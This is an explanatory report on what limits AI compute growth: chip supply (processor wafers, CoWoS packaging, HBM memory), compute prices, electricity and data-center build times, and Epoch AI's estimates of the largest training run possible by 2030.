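# Hardware bottlenecks in AI progress: chip supply, compute costs, inference-time scaling and the retreat from open publication

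## What AI compute is and when it counts as a bottleneck

Compute is the amount of computation that an AI developer has available or uses. It comes from specialised chips that run by the thousand in data centers. AI companies have improved their models in large part by using more compute every year, so the supply of chips, and of the electricity and money needed to run them, directly affects how fast AI can advance. Leaders of most major AI companies say publicly that they want more chips than they can buy. Know-how can substitute for chips, but several of these companies have stopped publishing much of what they know about building models.

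### Chips, operations and models

Most AI chips are GPUs (graphics processing units). Engineers first built GPUs to draw images, which takes many small calculations done at the same time, and training an AI model takes the same kind of work. Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium also do this work, but they weren't developed from graphics chips. All of these chips are called AI accelerators.

The unit of computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on real numbers, such as a multiplication. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, can perform up to about 10^15 (a million billion) FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers and about twice as many with 8-bit numbers. Newer chips are much faster, so the number of chips is a poor measure of total computing power. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, therefore converts every chip into H100-equivalents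 by its peak 8-bit speed (*Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*). According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), chip designers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were already running.

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is a long chain of multiplications and additions. Its result depends on the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, which often total hundreds of billions. Text goes in and comes out as tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. Training sets the parameters. The model predicts the next token in a huge body of text, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Later stages add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to success. Inference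 means running the trained model to produce output.

During inference, a model performs about two operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about six, two for the prediction and about four to calculate how to adjust the parameters. This gives the usual approximation, which *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) states as C ≈ 6ND, where C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

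Epoch AI estimates that training Meta's 405-billion-parameter model, Llama 3.1 405B, took 4×10^25 FLOP on 16,000 H100s over 72 days. The formula then implies about 16 trillion tokens of text. At peak speed, the same chips would have done about 10^26 operations in that time, so Meta got about 40% of peak performance and lost the rest to waiting for data and other overhead. The largest run with a public estimate, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5×10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

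### Why more compute has meant better models

Developers kept paying for larger runs because the returns were predictable. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, measured how a language model's loss changes with its size, its data and its compute. Loss is a score for how badly the model predicts the next token, so lower is better. The relation is a power law, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, writes with a floor:

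$$L(C) = L_{\infty} + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024) notes that researchers commonly interpret it as the unpredictability of language itself. A and α are constants that researchers fit to experiments. Under this formula, every tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the loss above L∞. The exponent α is small for language models. If α is 0.05, for example, ten times the compute removes about 11% of the loss above L∞, and halving that loss takes about a million times the compute.

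These returns diminish steeply, but they were still good enough to build an industry on because the curve holds over many orders of magnitude. A developer can fit the curve on small, cheap runs and forecast the loss of a large run before paying for it. The forecast assumes that model size and the amount of training text are sensibly balanced, because extra text does little for a model that is too small, and extra parameters are wasted when there is too little text.

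The scaling law predicts loss, which is only loosely connected to what people care about, such as whether a model can fix a bug or check a proof. Nobody has settled why the law holds, either. One popular suggestion is that it comes from power laws already present in the data, such as the regular way word frequencies fall off in any language, but *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) treats the question as open. The evidence that more compute makes models more useful therefore comes mostly from experience with past models. According to Epoch AI's 2024 study of scaling, GPT-4 (2023) took about 10,000 times the training compute of GPT-2 (2019), and it could solve problems where GPT-2 could produce only rudimentary text.

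Chips were only part of that difference, because methods improved too. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute a method needs to reach a given level of performance. *Effective compute* is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a chosen date. For example, if methods found since the start of 2024 reach the same loss with a quarter of the compute, a developer that has also tripled its physical compute has twelve times the effective compute it had then. In the scaling law, the gain in efficiency has the same effect as adding chips.

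How far better methods can replace scale in practice is harder to determine. *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), a yearly survey from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (Stanford HAI), compares OLMo 3.1 Think 32B with Grok 4. OLMo has nearly 90 times fewer parameters but gets comparable results on several benchmarks, which the report credits to careful selection and cleaning of training data. The word "comparable" overstates some of these results. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, OLMo scored 78.1%, while every other model in the chart scored above 91%. Parameter count is also only one factor in training compute, so the example doesn't show a 90-fold saving in compute, but it does show that better data can make up for a good deal of missing hardware.

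### What developers do with their chips

A developer divides its compute among experiments, training runs for the models it will release, and inference for customers. The training runs for released models take a surprisingly small share. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and only about a tenth of that on the final runs of released models. The rest went to trial runs at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that were never released. The share for final runs was about 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese developers whose stock-market filings in Hong Kong made the calculation possible. These are shares of spending, and shares of computing operations could differ because experiments leave chips idle more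 often than a big run does.

Inference is the part of AI compute that grows as a company gains customers. According to press reports collected by Epoch AI, OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on inference in 2024, well under half of what it spent on research and development. By 2025, the company split its compute about evenly between the two, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

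The division matters because a company can move many of its chips from one use to another, so the size of its latest training run is a poor measure of how much compute it has. A shortage may lead to tighter limits for customers, or to experiments that researchers never run, while the flagship training run goes ahead on schedule. Conversely, OpenAI used around 100 times as much training compute for each new whole-number generation of GPT until GPT-5 broke the pattern, but Epoch AI points out that data center construction continued.

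### When a shortage is a bottleneck

A binding constraint is the only input that would raise output now if there were more of it. For example, a data center with 100 megawatts of power can run about 59,000 H100s, since each needs up to 1,700 watts including its share of cooling and other equipment. If the owner has 40,000 H100s, chips are the binding constraint, and each additional chip adds compute. If the owner has 80,000, power is the binding constraint, and additional chips would sit unused.

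The main limit on AI compute can change within months. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) argues that power was the most common limit in 2024 and 2025 and that chip production took its place in 2026. CNAS, the Center for a New American Security, is a Washington think tank that wants tighter controls on chip exports to China. A chip shortage strengthens its case, but the chip and AI executives it quotes describe the same shift. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the bottleneck "goes back and forth". It also differs between companies at any one time. Microsoft still named energy as its main concern in late 2025, a few months before OpenAI executives named chips.

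"GPU bottleneck" can mean at least three different things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

**The world's stock of chips grows more slowly.** This meaning of "bottleneck" bears most directly on the frontier of AI. If methods did not improve, a step as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 would take under seven years with training compute quadrupling every year, and over thirteen with it only doubling. Epoch AI reports that the computing capacity chip companies add each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and that signs of a further slowdown since then are not statistically significant. These figures measure additions, so the total stock keeps rising as long as companies add more capacity than they retire.

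**Compute costs more.** Chip prices can mislead, so the better measure is the price of a given amount of computation. Nvidia's flagship chip cost $5,700 in 2016 and $34,000 in 2022, but the later chip does seventeen times as much computation per dollar, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Compute therefore got cheaper for most of the past decade even as chip prices rose. A real increase in the cost of compute shows up as a higher hourly rent for the same type of chip.

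**Access to AI compute is uneven.** Since 2022, about 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to the import records behind Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Access is also uneven within the United States. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The federal program that gives academic researchers access to compute had $30 million for the whole fiscal year, and CNAS warns that rising prices may shut these researchers out. Even buyers with enough money can't always get more compute, because long-term contracts lock up much of the production capacity.

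Events in 2025 and 2026 show how much these meanings can differ. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, but Epoch AI noted in May 2026 that the price of an hour on a GPU had risen by about 30% in the first months of that year. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* put the rise at 40% for one-year H100 contracts, which GMT8 Press reported as a move from $1.70 to $2.35 an hour between October 2025 and March 2026. Sources in TrendForce's *NVIDIA H100 Rentals in China Reportedly Up 20%–30% as Token Demand Surges* thought the true figure was lower. All agree that the price rose, although the price of renting a chip that is already several years old normally falls.

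Compute prices can rise even while supply is growing quickly, if demand grows faster. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that the world's capacity to produce tokens was growing 3.4-fold a year and demand for tokens about tenfold. Epoch AI stresses that the demand figure is shaky, because it relies on total token counts from Google and others, and a token from a small model takes far less compute than one from a large model. But if demand outgrows supply at all, rents climb until enough would-be users drop out. Similarly, in 2023 a step in chip assembly was holding back production, according to CNAS, yet new capacity was still growing about sixfold. High prices are therefore weak evidence that AI progress is about to slow.

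The distribution of chips also affects how long the leading companies' compute can grow faster than the world total. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15 to 20% of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025, and both had been growing faster than the world stock. In an example from Epoch AI, two companies that start with 20% and grow a third faster than the world total would hold about 80% within five years. After that, their growth could not much exceed the world's. Until then, the leading companies' compute can grow quickly even if chip production grows slowly, as everyone else's share shrinks.

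### Why publication belongs to the same question

An idea that halves the compute a model needs helps a developer short of chips as much as doubling its chips would. A chip in one company's data center is unavailable to other companies, but any number of developers can use an idea at once if they know it. Publishing the idea therefore raises effective compute for every developer able to apply it. If the discoverer keeps it secret, only its own effective compute rises, and other developers must use their own chips to find the same method.

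If a developer uses nine tenths of its research compute to find out what works, as OpenAI's spending suggests, a rival that already knows could in principle avoid most of that expense. Rivals can learn what works from publications, and Denain and Wu also list rumors, training on a leading model's output, and simply knowing that something is possible. They reasoned that companies behind the frontier should therefore use a larger share of their research compute for final training runs. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai does not, and the test is inconclusive because it covers only three companies and has wide error margins.

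Stanford HAI found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, parameter counts, dataset sizes or training time of several of their most resource-intensive models. Without the parameter count (N) and dataset size (D), outsiders can't use the formula 6ND to calculate training compute. They have to work from power capacity, chip sales and reported spending instead, which makes it harder to tell how much of a new model's improvement came from chips and how much from ideas.

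## How AI chips are made and which step limits supply

Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design AI chips but pay a small group of other firms, most of them in Taiwan and South Korea, for the processors, memory and assembly. Every chip needs all three, so the scarcest one limits how many chips can be finished.

### From silicon wafer to server

A factory (a "fab") makes an accelerator's processor by building circuits layer by layer on a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 mm across. Manufacturers name each generation of the process by a length in nanometres, and a lower number means a newer process with denser circuits. The leading accelerators of 2024 and 2025 used 5nm and 3nm processes. TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips to other firms' designs, has roughly 90% of world capacity for such processes, according to the analysts' estimate in Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip components data.

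TSMC cuts each finished wafer into dies, rectangles that each hold one copy of the circuit. Lithography machines print the circuits in steps that cover at most 26 by 33 mm, which limits the size of a die. In its Blackwell generation, Nvidia gets around this limit by joining two large dies in one chip.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory dies that sit beside the processor and supply it with data quickly. Only three companies make HBM in volume: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. The amount per chip has risen fast, from 80 gigabytes (GB) in Nvidia's H100 to 141 GB in the H200 and 288 GB in the B300, a Blackwell chip.

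Advanced packaging joins processor and memory. In TSMC's version, CoWoS ("chip on wafer on substrate"), the processor dies and memory stacks lie side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with very dense wiring. Ordinary packaging can't fit enough connections between the two, so nearly all high-end accelerators have used CoWoS. TSMC also makes processors in Arizona, but it flies those wafers to Taiwan because all of its packaging plants are there, according to TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS*. A failure at this stage is expensive because it wastes the processor and memory already on the package.

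An Nvidia processor spends one to four weeks in wafer testing and cutting, then about eight more weeks in packaging, final assembly and testing. Taiwanese contract manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta then build the chips into servers with ordinary processors (CPUs), network equipment and cooling. Epoch AI's component data stop at the finished chip, so they would not show a shortage of server parts.

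### How the scarcest part sets output

Epoch AI calculates how many wafers and how much memory a given number of chips requires. Turned round, the same relations give the largest number of finished chips, N, that a given supply allows:

$$N = p \cdot \min\left(\frac{W d y}{k},\; C n,\; \frac{M}{h}\right)$$

The first term is for processors, where W is the number of wafers, d is the number of dies on each wafer, y is the fraction of dies that work, and each chip needs k working dies. The second is for packaging, where C is the capacity in wafers and n is the number of packages that fit on each. The third is M gigabytes of HBM divided by the h gigabytes that each chip carries. The factor p is the fraction of packages that survive assembly.

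For example, the B300 has two dies and 288 GB of memory. We assume that 60% of the dies work, within the 50 to 85% range that Epoch AI gives for advanced processes, and that 95% of packages survive. About 60 dies of nearly the maximum size fit on a wafer. The interposer has to hold two dies and eight memory stacks of 11 by 11 mm each, which takes roughly 52 by 55 mm, so about 16 interposers fit on a wafer. The monthly supplies in this example are invented.

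| Part | Supply in one month | Chips per unit of supply | Chips before assembly losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor wafers | 30,000 | 18 per wafer | 540,000 |
| Packaging wafers | 30,000 | 16 per wafer | 480,000 |
| HBM | 120 million GB | 1 per 288 GB | 417,000 |

Memory runs out first, limiting the month's output to about 396,000 chips after assembly losses. Adding processor wafers would not raise output, and adding memory would help only until its supply had grown by 15%, when packaging would become the limit. Which supply runs out first also depends on the chip's design. An H100 needs much less memory, so the same 120 million GB would be enough for 1.5 million of them, and memory would no longer be the limit.

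Actual supplies were much less balanced than this. Epoch AI estimates that the world produced about 640,000 5nm-class wafers in the last quarter of 2025, which would have been enough for about 11 million B300s at the yields above. TSMC's packaging capacity in the same quarter, about 200,000 wafers, was enough for only 3 million. Most of the 5nm-class wafers went into phones, PCs and other products that don't need CoWoS.

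### What AI chips consumed in 2024 and 2025

Chip designers don't publish how many wafers or memory stacks they use, so Epoch AI estimates this from chip sales. It shifts its sales estimates back eight to ten weeks to match when the parts were used, then adds chips that companies had made but not sold, such as the 600,000 to 700,000 H20s that Nvidia couldn't sell in 2025 because of US export rules. It multiplies the number of chips by the parts in each one to get total consumption.

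Epoch AI estimates the world supply of each part differently. For processors, it divides TSMC's published revenue from each process by an estimated price per wafer, about $20,000 at 3nm and $17,500 at 5nm. For packaging, it assumes capacity changed steadily between analysts' year-end figures. It measures HBM in dollars because Micron has estimated the value of the whole market, at $18 billion for 2024 and $35 billion for 2025.

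By this method, the four American designers used about 87% of CoWoS packaging capacity in 2025 and 90% of HBM by value, but only about 10% of advanced processor wafers. A separate Epoch AI analysis, which assumes a longer manufacturing lag and treats inventories more simply, finds a similar gap, with packaging above 90% and wafers at 12%.

The quarterly figures suggest that CoWoS capacity ran short first, then HBM. The four designers took 98% of CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025. TSMC then expanded, and their share fell to between 83 and 86% for the rest of the year. Their share of HBM rose from between 64 and 68% during 2024 to 97% at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) attributes the rise to memory-heavy chips and to export controls, which shut Chinese buyers out of the market.

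If HBM were made only for AI, AI's share of it would be near 100% even in a glut, so the case for a memory shortage also rests on SK Hynix and Micron having sold out for the year. The 97% figure is also uncertain, because Epoch AI had to guess when Nvidia acquired the memory in its year-end inventory. AI's 10% share of processor wafers doesn't mean that they were plentiful. TSMC's advanced fabs were heavily used, but AI chip designers could outbid phone makers for space in them. They couldn't get much more CoWoS by outbidding other customers, since nearly all of it already went to AI.

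Spending shifted towards memory over the same two years. Epoch AI estimates that HBM rose from 52% of component costs in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, while packaging fell from 19% to 15%. If every cost were at the unfavourable end of its range, HBM's share could have been as high as 62% in early 2024 and as low as 54% in late 2025. Total component spending by the four designers grew from $22 billion to $52 billion a year, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. Part of the growth in HBM spending came from putting more memory on each chip, so HBM's rising share does not reflect scarcity alone.

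### Packaging capacity in late 2026

TSMC doesn't disclose its CoWoS capacity, and published estimates for 2026 differ by tens of thousands of wafers a month. In mid-2025, DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publication, expected 88,000 by the end of 2026. By March 2026, Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, was reporting a TSMC target of 125,000. In June, TrendForce (2026) reported investors' estimates of 120,000 to 140,000.

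The autumn reports also differ. Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia, Chipmakers Face Higher Costs?* gives more than 130,000, citing Taiwan's China Times. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* gives just over 106,000, citing industry estimates collected by TrendForce.

These figures probably conflict partly because they count different things. The figure of 106,000 wafers a month may be an average for the year, and the higher figures may be the capacity TSMC reaches late in the year, though the reports don't say so. Capacity that rose steadily from 70,000 to 140,000 wafers a month over a year would average 105,000. A still higher figure, nearly 200,000, covers the whole industry, adding 50,000 to 60,000 wafers from outside packaging firms to TSMC's own.

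For 2027, Tom's Hardware gives a target of 227,000 wafers a month, China Times gives 200,000, and Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, reports at least 200,000. These are more likely year-end levels than averages, since an average of 227,000 would require output to more than double again within months. DIGITIMES forecasts that TSMC's customers will want 2.165 million CoWoS wafers in 2027, or about 180,000 a month, according to 聯合新聞網's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*. If TSMC goes from about 135,000 wafers a month to between 200,000 and 227,000 over the year, its average will be about 170,000 to 180,000. Packaging would then roughly match demand, with no spare capacity to absorb a delay in the expansion.

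Wafers per month is also an imperfect measure of chip output, because packages are getting larger. TSMC's largest mass-produced package now covers 5.5 times the area of the largest possible die, and Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap* describes plans for 9.5 times in 2027 and 14 times in 2028. At most five interposers of the 2028 size could fit on a wafer. Each would hold far more processors and memory than a B300, so the number of chips could fall while total computing power rises.

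TSMC is reportedly considering raising CoWoS prices by 10 to 20%, which gives some idea of how tight packaging supply remains. It hasn't confirmed this, and the reports may all come from the same supply-chain sources. The direct effect on accelerator costs would be small. Packaging was 15% of component costs at the end of 2025, so a 20% increase would add about 3% to the total. TSMC may also raise wafer prices by 5 to 10% and charge customers up to 25% extra for capacity beyond their allotment. That surcharge is a better sign of scarcity, since the customers paying it would be those who would use additional supply.

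Testing can limit chip supply even when packaging capacity grows. Tom's Hardware reports that a Blackwell chip takes three to four times as long to test as its predecessor, and that the next generation, Rubin, could take up to seven times as long. If the test time for each chip triples, the same testers can check only a third as many chips. TSMC has to buy more equipment just to keep output level. Delivery of that equipment used to take three to six months and now takes up to eight, or seven to nine according to Chen.

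### The memory shortage

In October 2026, Samsung said that it had already allocated its entire 2027 output of HBM4, the newest generation of high-bandwidth memory. It expects the shortage to worsen in 2027 and continue into 2028. CNews' *Тотальный дефицит памяти продолжится не менее двух лет* (2026) quotes a Samsung executive who attributes the shortage to the larger dies and additional metal layers that coming generations need, and to manufacturers already moving production lines from ordinary memory to HBM. Fewer large dies fit on each wafer, so a factory can process the same number of wafers and deliver fewer HBM stacks. Moving production lines to HBM also reduces the supply of ordinary memory, which raises its price for buyers of phones and laptops.

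SK Hynix expects memory demand to exceed supply through 2030. The company says it has sold all of its memory output until 2029, but its signed long-term agreements cover only a little over half of capacity for 2027 and 2028, according to 聯合新聞網's *SK海力士：記憶體缺到2030年 已與14家主要客戶簽長約*. Those sales therefore seem to include orders that are less firm than long-term contracts. Samsung has long-term contracts for 60 to 70% of its capacity.

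The memory shortage is hard to doubt. SK Hynix had an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won on revenue of 104.6 trillion in the third quarter of 2026, a margin of about 80%, and margins that high don't last in a market with spare capacity. Memory makers' forecasts that the shortage will last through 2030 are much less certain, because they depend on AI spending several years ahead. The makers also profit when customers believe these forecasts, since worried customers sign longer contracts at higher prices. TechRadar's *'Supply shortage to persist through 2030'* makes roughly this point.

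### Why suppliers expand slowly

Cloud companies can raise their orders within months, but a new chip fab takes two to three years to build. Hindustan Times' *The AI rush is hitting a bottleneck* compared the investment plans of about 50 makers of chips, chipmaking tools, servers, network gear and cooling equipment with those of five big cloud companies. Between 2024 and 2026, the cloud companies tripled their capital spending to more than $750 billion. The suppliers raised theirs by half and will invest less than a third as much as the cloud companies.

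Some of the gap exists because a data center owner's spending also pays for land, buildings and the suppliers' profits. Suppliers also have good reasons to be careful. A fab that TSMC approves today will serve demand in 2029, and TSMC will still bear most of the cost if that demand fails to appear. If TSMC builds too little, it loses some sales but can charge more for the rest. This favours caution as long as no rival can take the lost sales, and TSMC has had few rivals at the leading edge. Its capital expenditure fell from about half of its sales in 2022 to a third in 2026, even as customers such as Sam Altman urged it to build more.

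Overbuilding is a real risk. Asian chip shares fell sharply in October 2026 on worries that AI companies would slow development or run short of money, as 박 (2026) reports in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"*. TSMC answered that it saw no sign of weaker demand. Rather than rely only on its customers' word, the company has sent its own staff to check on construction and power supply at American data centers, according to the transcript in 张, *台积电法说会*.

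Customers can get suppliers to build faster by taking on risk, for example by signing a long-term contract that commits them to buy part of a plant's output before the plant exists. Some of SK Hynix's customers have reportedly gone further and offered to pay for new production lines and the lithography machines in them.

Suppliers are now expanding faster than they did a few years ago. TSMC plans to spend $60 to 64 billion in 2026 and is building or equipping about 20 fabs at once. In the past, it typically had four or five under construction, according to SMM's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns*. TSMC also used to stop adding capacity to a process once it reached the planned level, but it no longer does. New 3nm fabs are due to start production in Taiwan in the first half of 2027, in Arizona in the third quarter of 2027, and in Taiwan and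 Japan in 2028.

Much of this will come too late to ease supply in 2027, which TSMC expects to be tighter than in 2026. The same is true of memory. Samsung raised its capital expenditure by 62% in 2026, to $63 billion, and still predicts a deeper shortage in 2027, according to Dir.bg's *Samsung предупреди за още по-тежък недостиг на памети през 2027 г*. SK Hynix plans a $13 billion plant that won't open until 2030.

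### Does the shortage just move from part to part?

Over the past few years, the chip industry is often said to have solved one shortage only to run into the next. Epoch AI's figures fit this account well up to the end of 2025, with packaging first and memory second. Epoch AI expects advanced processors to become a more serious constraint as AI chips move to 3nm. In *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3*, techsoda argues that in 2026 packaging was catching up with demand and the real constraint had become the allocation of HBM, which depends on which suppliers Nvidia has certified for its chips.

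Certification can decide which memory maker wins Nvidia's orders, but it is less likely to be what limits world output. By June 2026, Nvidia had certified all three makers for Rubin, and memory that Nvidia rejects can still go to other chip designers. Certification would reduce total output only if it left usable HBM capacity idle, and all three makers say they are sold out.

The claim that packaging had eased also looks premature. It rests on the June forecast, relayed by TrendForce, that the gap between CoWoS supply and demand would shrink from about 20% to 10% by the end of the year, which would still be a shortage. In July, TSMC's chief executive called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). By September, 3nm wafers, 2nm wafers and CoWoS were all in short supply, according to *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and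 CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026). Memory was also short. The 2026 shortage therefore seems to have spread to more parts of the supply chain rather than moved from one to another.

This is consistent with the formula for output, in which usually only one part is binding, because the formula describes a single chip and a single set of supplies. Nvidia, Google and Amazon have different chips and contracts, so one may lack memory while another lacks packaging. Shortages can also differ between types of packaging. In mid-2025, there was spare capacity for CoWoS-S, the older version, while capacity for CoWoS-L, which Blackwell needs, remained tight. Suppliers' planning also tends to keep these limits close to each other, because nobody wants to build packaging lines for processors or memory that won't arrive.

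The difference affects whether a single investment can end the shortage. In the invented example above, 15% more memory raises output by 15%, but any further memory adds nothing until packaging grows too. If all three parts ran out at nearly the same point, adding more of only one would barely raise output.

Other products can also use up any capacity that becomes available. AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with software tools, need more CPUs than chatbots do. Morgan Stanley estimates that agent systems need one CPU for every GPU, compared with one for every twelve GPUs in chatbot systems. The newest server CPUs from Nvidia and AMD also need advanced packaging, so they compete with accelerators for the same packaging lines.

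Relieving each shortage still let output rise until it reached the next, higher limit. As the constraint shifted from packaging to memory, the four designers' quarterly spending on components grew more than fivefold in two years, from $3.2 billion to $17.4 billion.

Chip designers can also avoid needing a large interposer by using Intel's packaging, which connects the dies through small silicon bridges in the substrate. DIGITIMES expects some of Amazon's Trainium 3 chips to use it from the first half of 2027, and Google's TPU v9 to follow in 2028. Taiwanese analysts expect Intel's capacity to be equivalent to 15,000 to 20,000 CoWoS wafers a month in 2027 and 40,000 to 45,000 in 2028. That is far less than TSMC's, but the 2028 figure is more than TSMC's CoWoS capacity at the end of 2024.

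## Electricity, construction time and the largest training run possible by 2030

AI chips need a building with enough electricity, cooling and network equipment to run them. A 2024 Epoch AI study concluded that electricity would limit the size of training runs before chip production did. AI data centers have since grown faster than the study assumed, and by 2026 the shortage of chips had become the more immediate problem.

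### From chips to a working data center

An H100 draws up to 700 watts. The rest of the server roughly doubles that, and cooling and power distribution add another 10 to 30%, according to *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper by Epoch AI and EPRI, the American electricity industry's research institute. With 20% for cooling and distribution, each chip needs about 1,700 watts (700 × 2 × 1.2). At that rate, the 16,000 H100s that trained Llama 3.1 405B needed 27 megawatts (MW), and 100,000 would need 170 MW. That is reasonably close to EPRI's figure of about 150 MW for xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis, which had at least 100,000 H100s.

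Published sizes of data centers are easy to misread because some include cooling and others don't. Epoch AI ranks sites by IT power, which covers only the computing equipment. Total power is about 1.2 times as high at sites run by companies such as Google and Amazon, and about 1.4 times as high at most others. By IT power, the largest AI data center operating in November 2026 was Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, with about 1,037 MW. Colossus 2 had 946 MW and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had 824 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). For comparison, San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. These estimates are often wrong by a third or so, which makes the order of the top three uncertain. The order also depends on the measure. Colossus 2 leads by computing capacity, since some chips do more computation per watt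 than others.

The parts of a data center take very different amounts of time to arrange:

| What the owner needs | Typical time in the US |
|---|---|
| Delivery of tens of thousands of GPUs | about 6 months |
| A building for hundreds of thousands of GPUs, with cooling and networking | 1 to 2 years |
| Electrical transformers | up to 2 years |
| A gas or solar power plant | under 2 years |
| A grid connection for a new power plant | about 5 years |
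| A new transmission line | about 10 years |

Connecting to the grid is by far the slowest step. Before a large new power plant or data center can connect, the grid operator has to study how it would change the flow of electricity and whether the network needs upgrades. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* argues that the United States has a backlog of these studies rather than a shortage of energy. The median power plant's wait for a connection has risen from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months.

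Data center owners can avoid much of this wait by generating their own electricity. xAI finished Colossus in 122 days and ran gas generators on the site until the grid could supply enough power. Amazon and Meta are building large gas plants next to their biggest data centers, according to Latitude Media's *How xAI set the tone for speed to power in 2025* (2025). Gas turbine manufacturers now have a backlog of orders. Even so, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

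### Epoch AI's 2024 study of the limits to 2030

In 2024, the largest training runs took about 5×10^25 FLOP, and training compute was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, the largest run in 2030 would take 2×10^29 FLOP, about 10,000 times as much as GPT-4's. Epoch AI examined whether power, chips, data or the minimum duration of a training step would prevent a run of that size. For power and chips, it estimated the supply in 2030, the share that one company could devote to a single run, and the number of operations this would allow. Nearly every input was uncertain, so Epoch AI drew values at random from plausible ranges many times and reported the spread of the results.

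| Limit | Available to one run in 2030 | Largest possible run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts (GW) | 10^28 to 3×10^29 |
| Power across many sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2×10^28 to 2×10^30 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5×10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6×10^28 to 2×10^32 |
| Duration of training steps | about nine months of consecutive steps | 3×10^30 to 10^32 |

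Epoch AI started its power estimate from the 27 MW needed to train Llama 3.1 405B. A run of 2×10^29 FLOP would use 5,000 times as much compute. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient by 2030, 8-bit numbers to double efficiency again, and training runs to last three times as long. Together, these changes reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 6 GW. Epoch AI also assumed that American data centers would grow from 40 GW to 90 GW and that ordinary computing would use 60 GW. If the leading AI company had a third of the remaining 30 GW and put 80% of its share into one run, it would have 8 GW for that run.

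Epoch AI expected chip production to grow by 30 to 100% a year, in line with packaging and memory. A run of 2×10^29 FLOP needs almost 20 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI's central estimate was that a single run could use 100 million.

The data limit follows from a common rule that a model should have about 20 training tokens for each parameter. Substituting D/20 for N in the formula C ≈ 6ND gives C ≈ 0.3D². A run of 2×10^29 FLOP would then need about 820 trillion tokens, but the indexed web has only about 500 trillion tokens of unique text. Epoch AI filled the gap with images and video. It assumed that an image or a second of video is worth about 22 tokens, with a range of 2 to 290, which is one reason the data estimate is so wide. Epoch AI left out synthetic data, which models generate and which could raise the limit considerably in subjects such as mathematics and programming, where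 a computer can check the answers.

Epoch AI calls the fourth limit the latency wall. A model trains on text in batches and has to finish one batch before it starts the next. For each batch, the calculation passes through the model's layers in order, forwards to make predictions and then backwards to work out how to adjust the parameters. Each layer needs four matrix multiplications in each direction. Starting a multiplication and passing the result between chips takes at least 14 microseconds, so each layer adds about 110 microseconds to every batch. Adding chips can't shorten this delay. Developers can use fewer, larger batches, but beyond a certain size the extra text in each batch does little to improve the model.

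For example, a model with 700 trillion parameters would need 14 quadrillion tokens. If each batch has 60 million tokens, the size rumored for GPT-4, training takes about 230 million steps. To finish in nine months, each step could last only a tenth of a second, enough for about 850 layers at 120 microseconds each. Under Epoch AI's assumptions, a model of this size has about that many layers, so it would be the largest that anyone could train in nine months. Training it would take about 6×10^31 FLOP. The range in the table also accounts for slower links between servers and larger batches for larger models. Even its low end is 15 times the size of the 2030 run, so the latency wall is unlikely to matter this decade.

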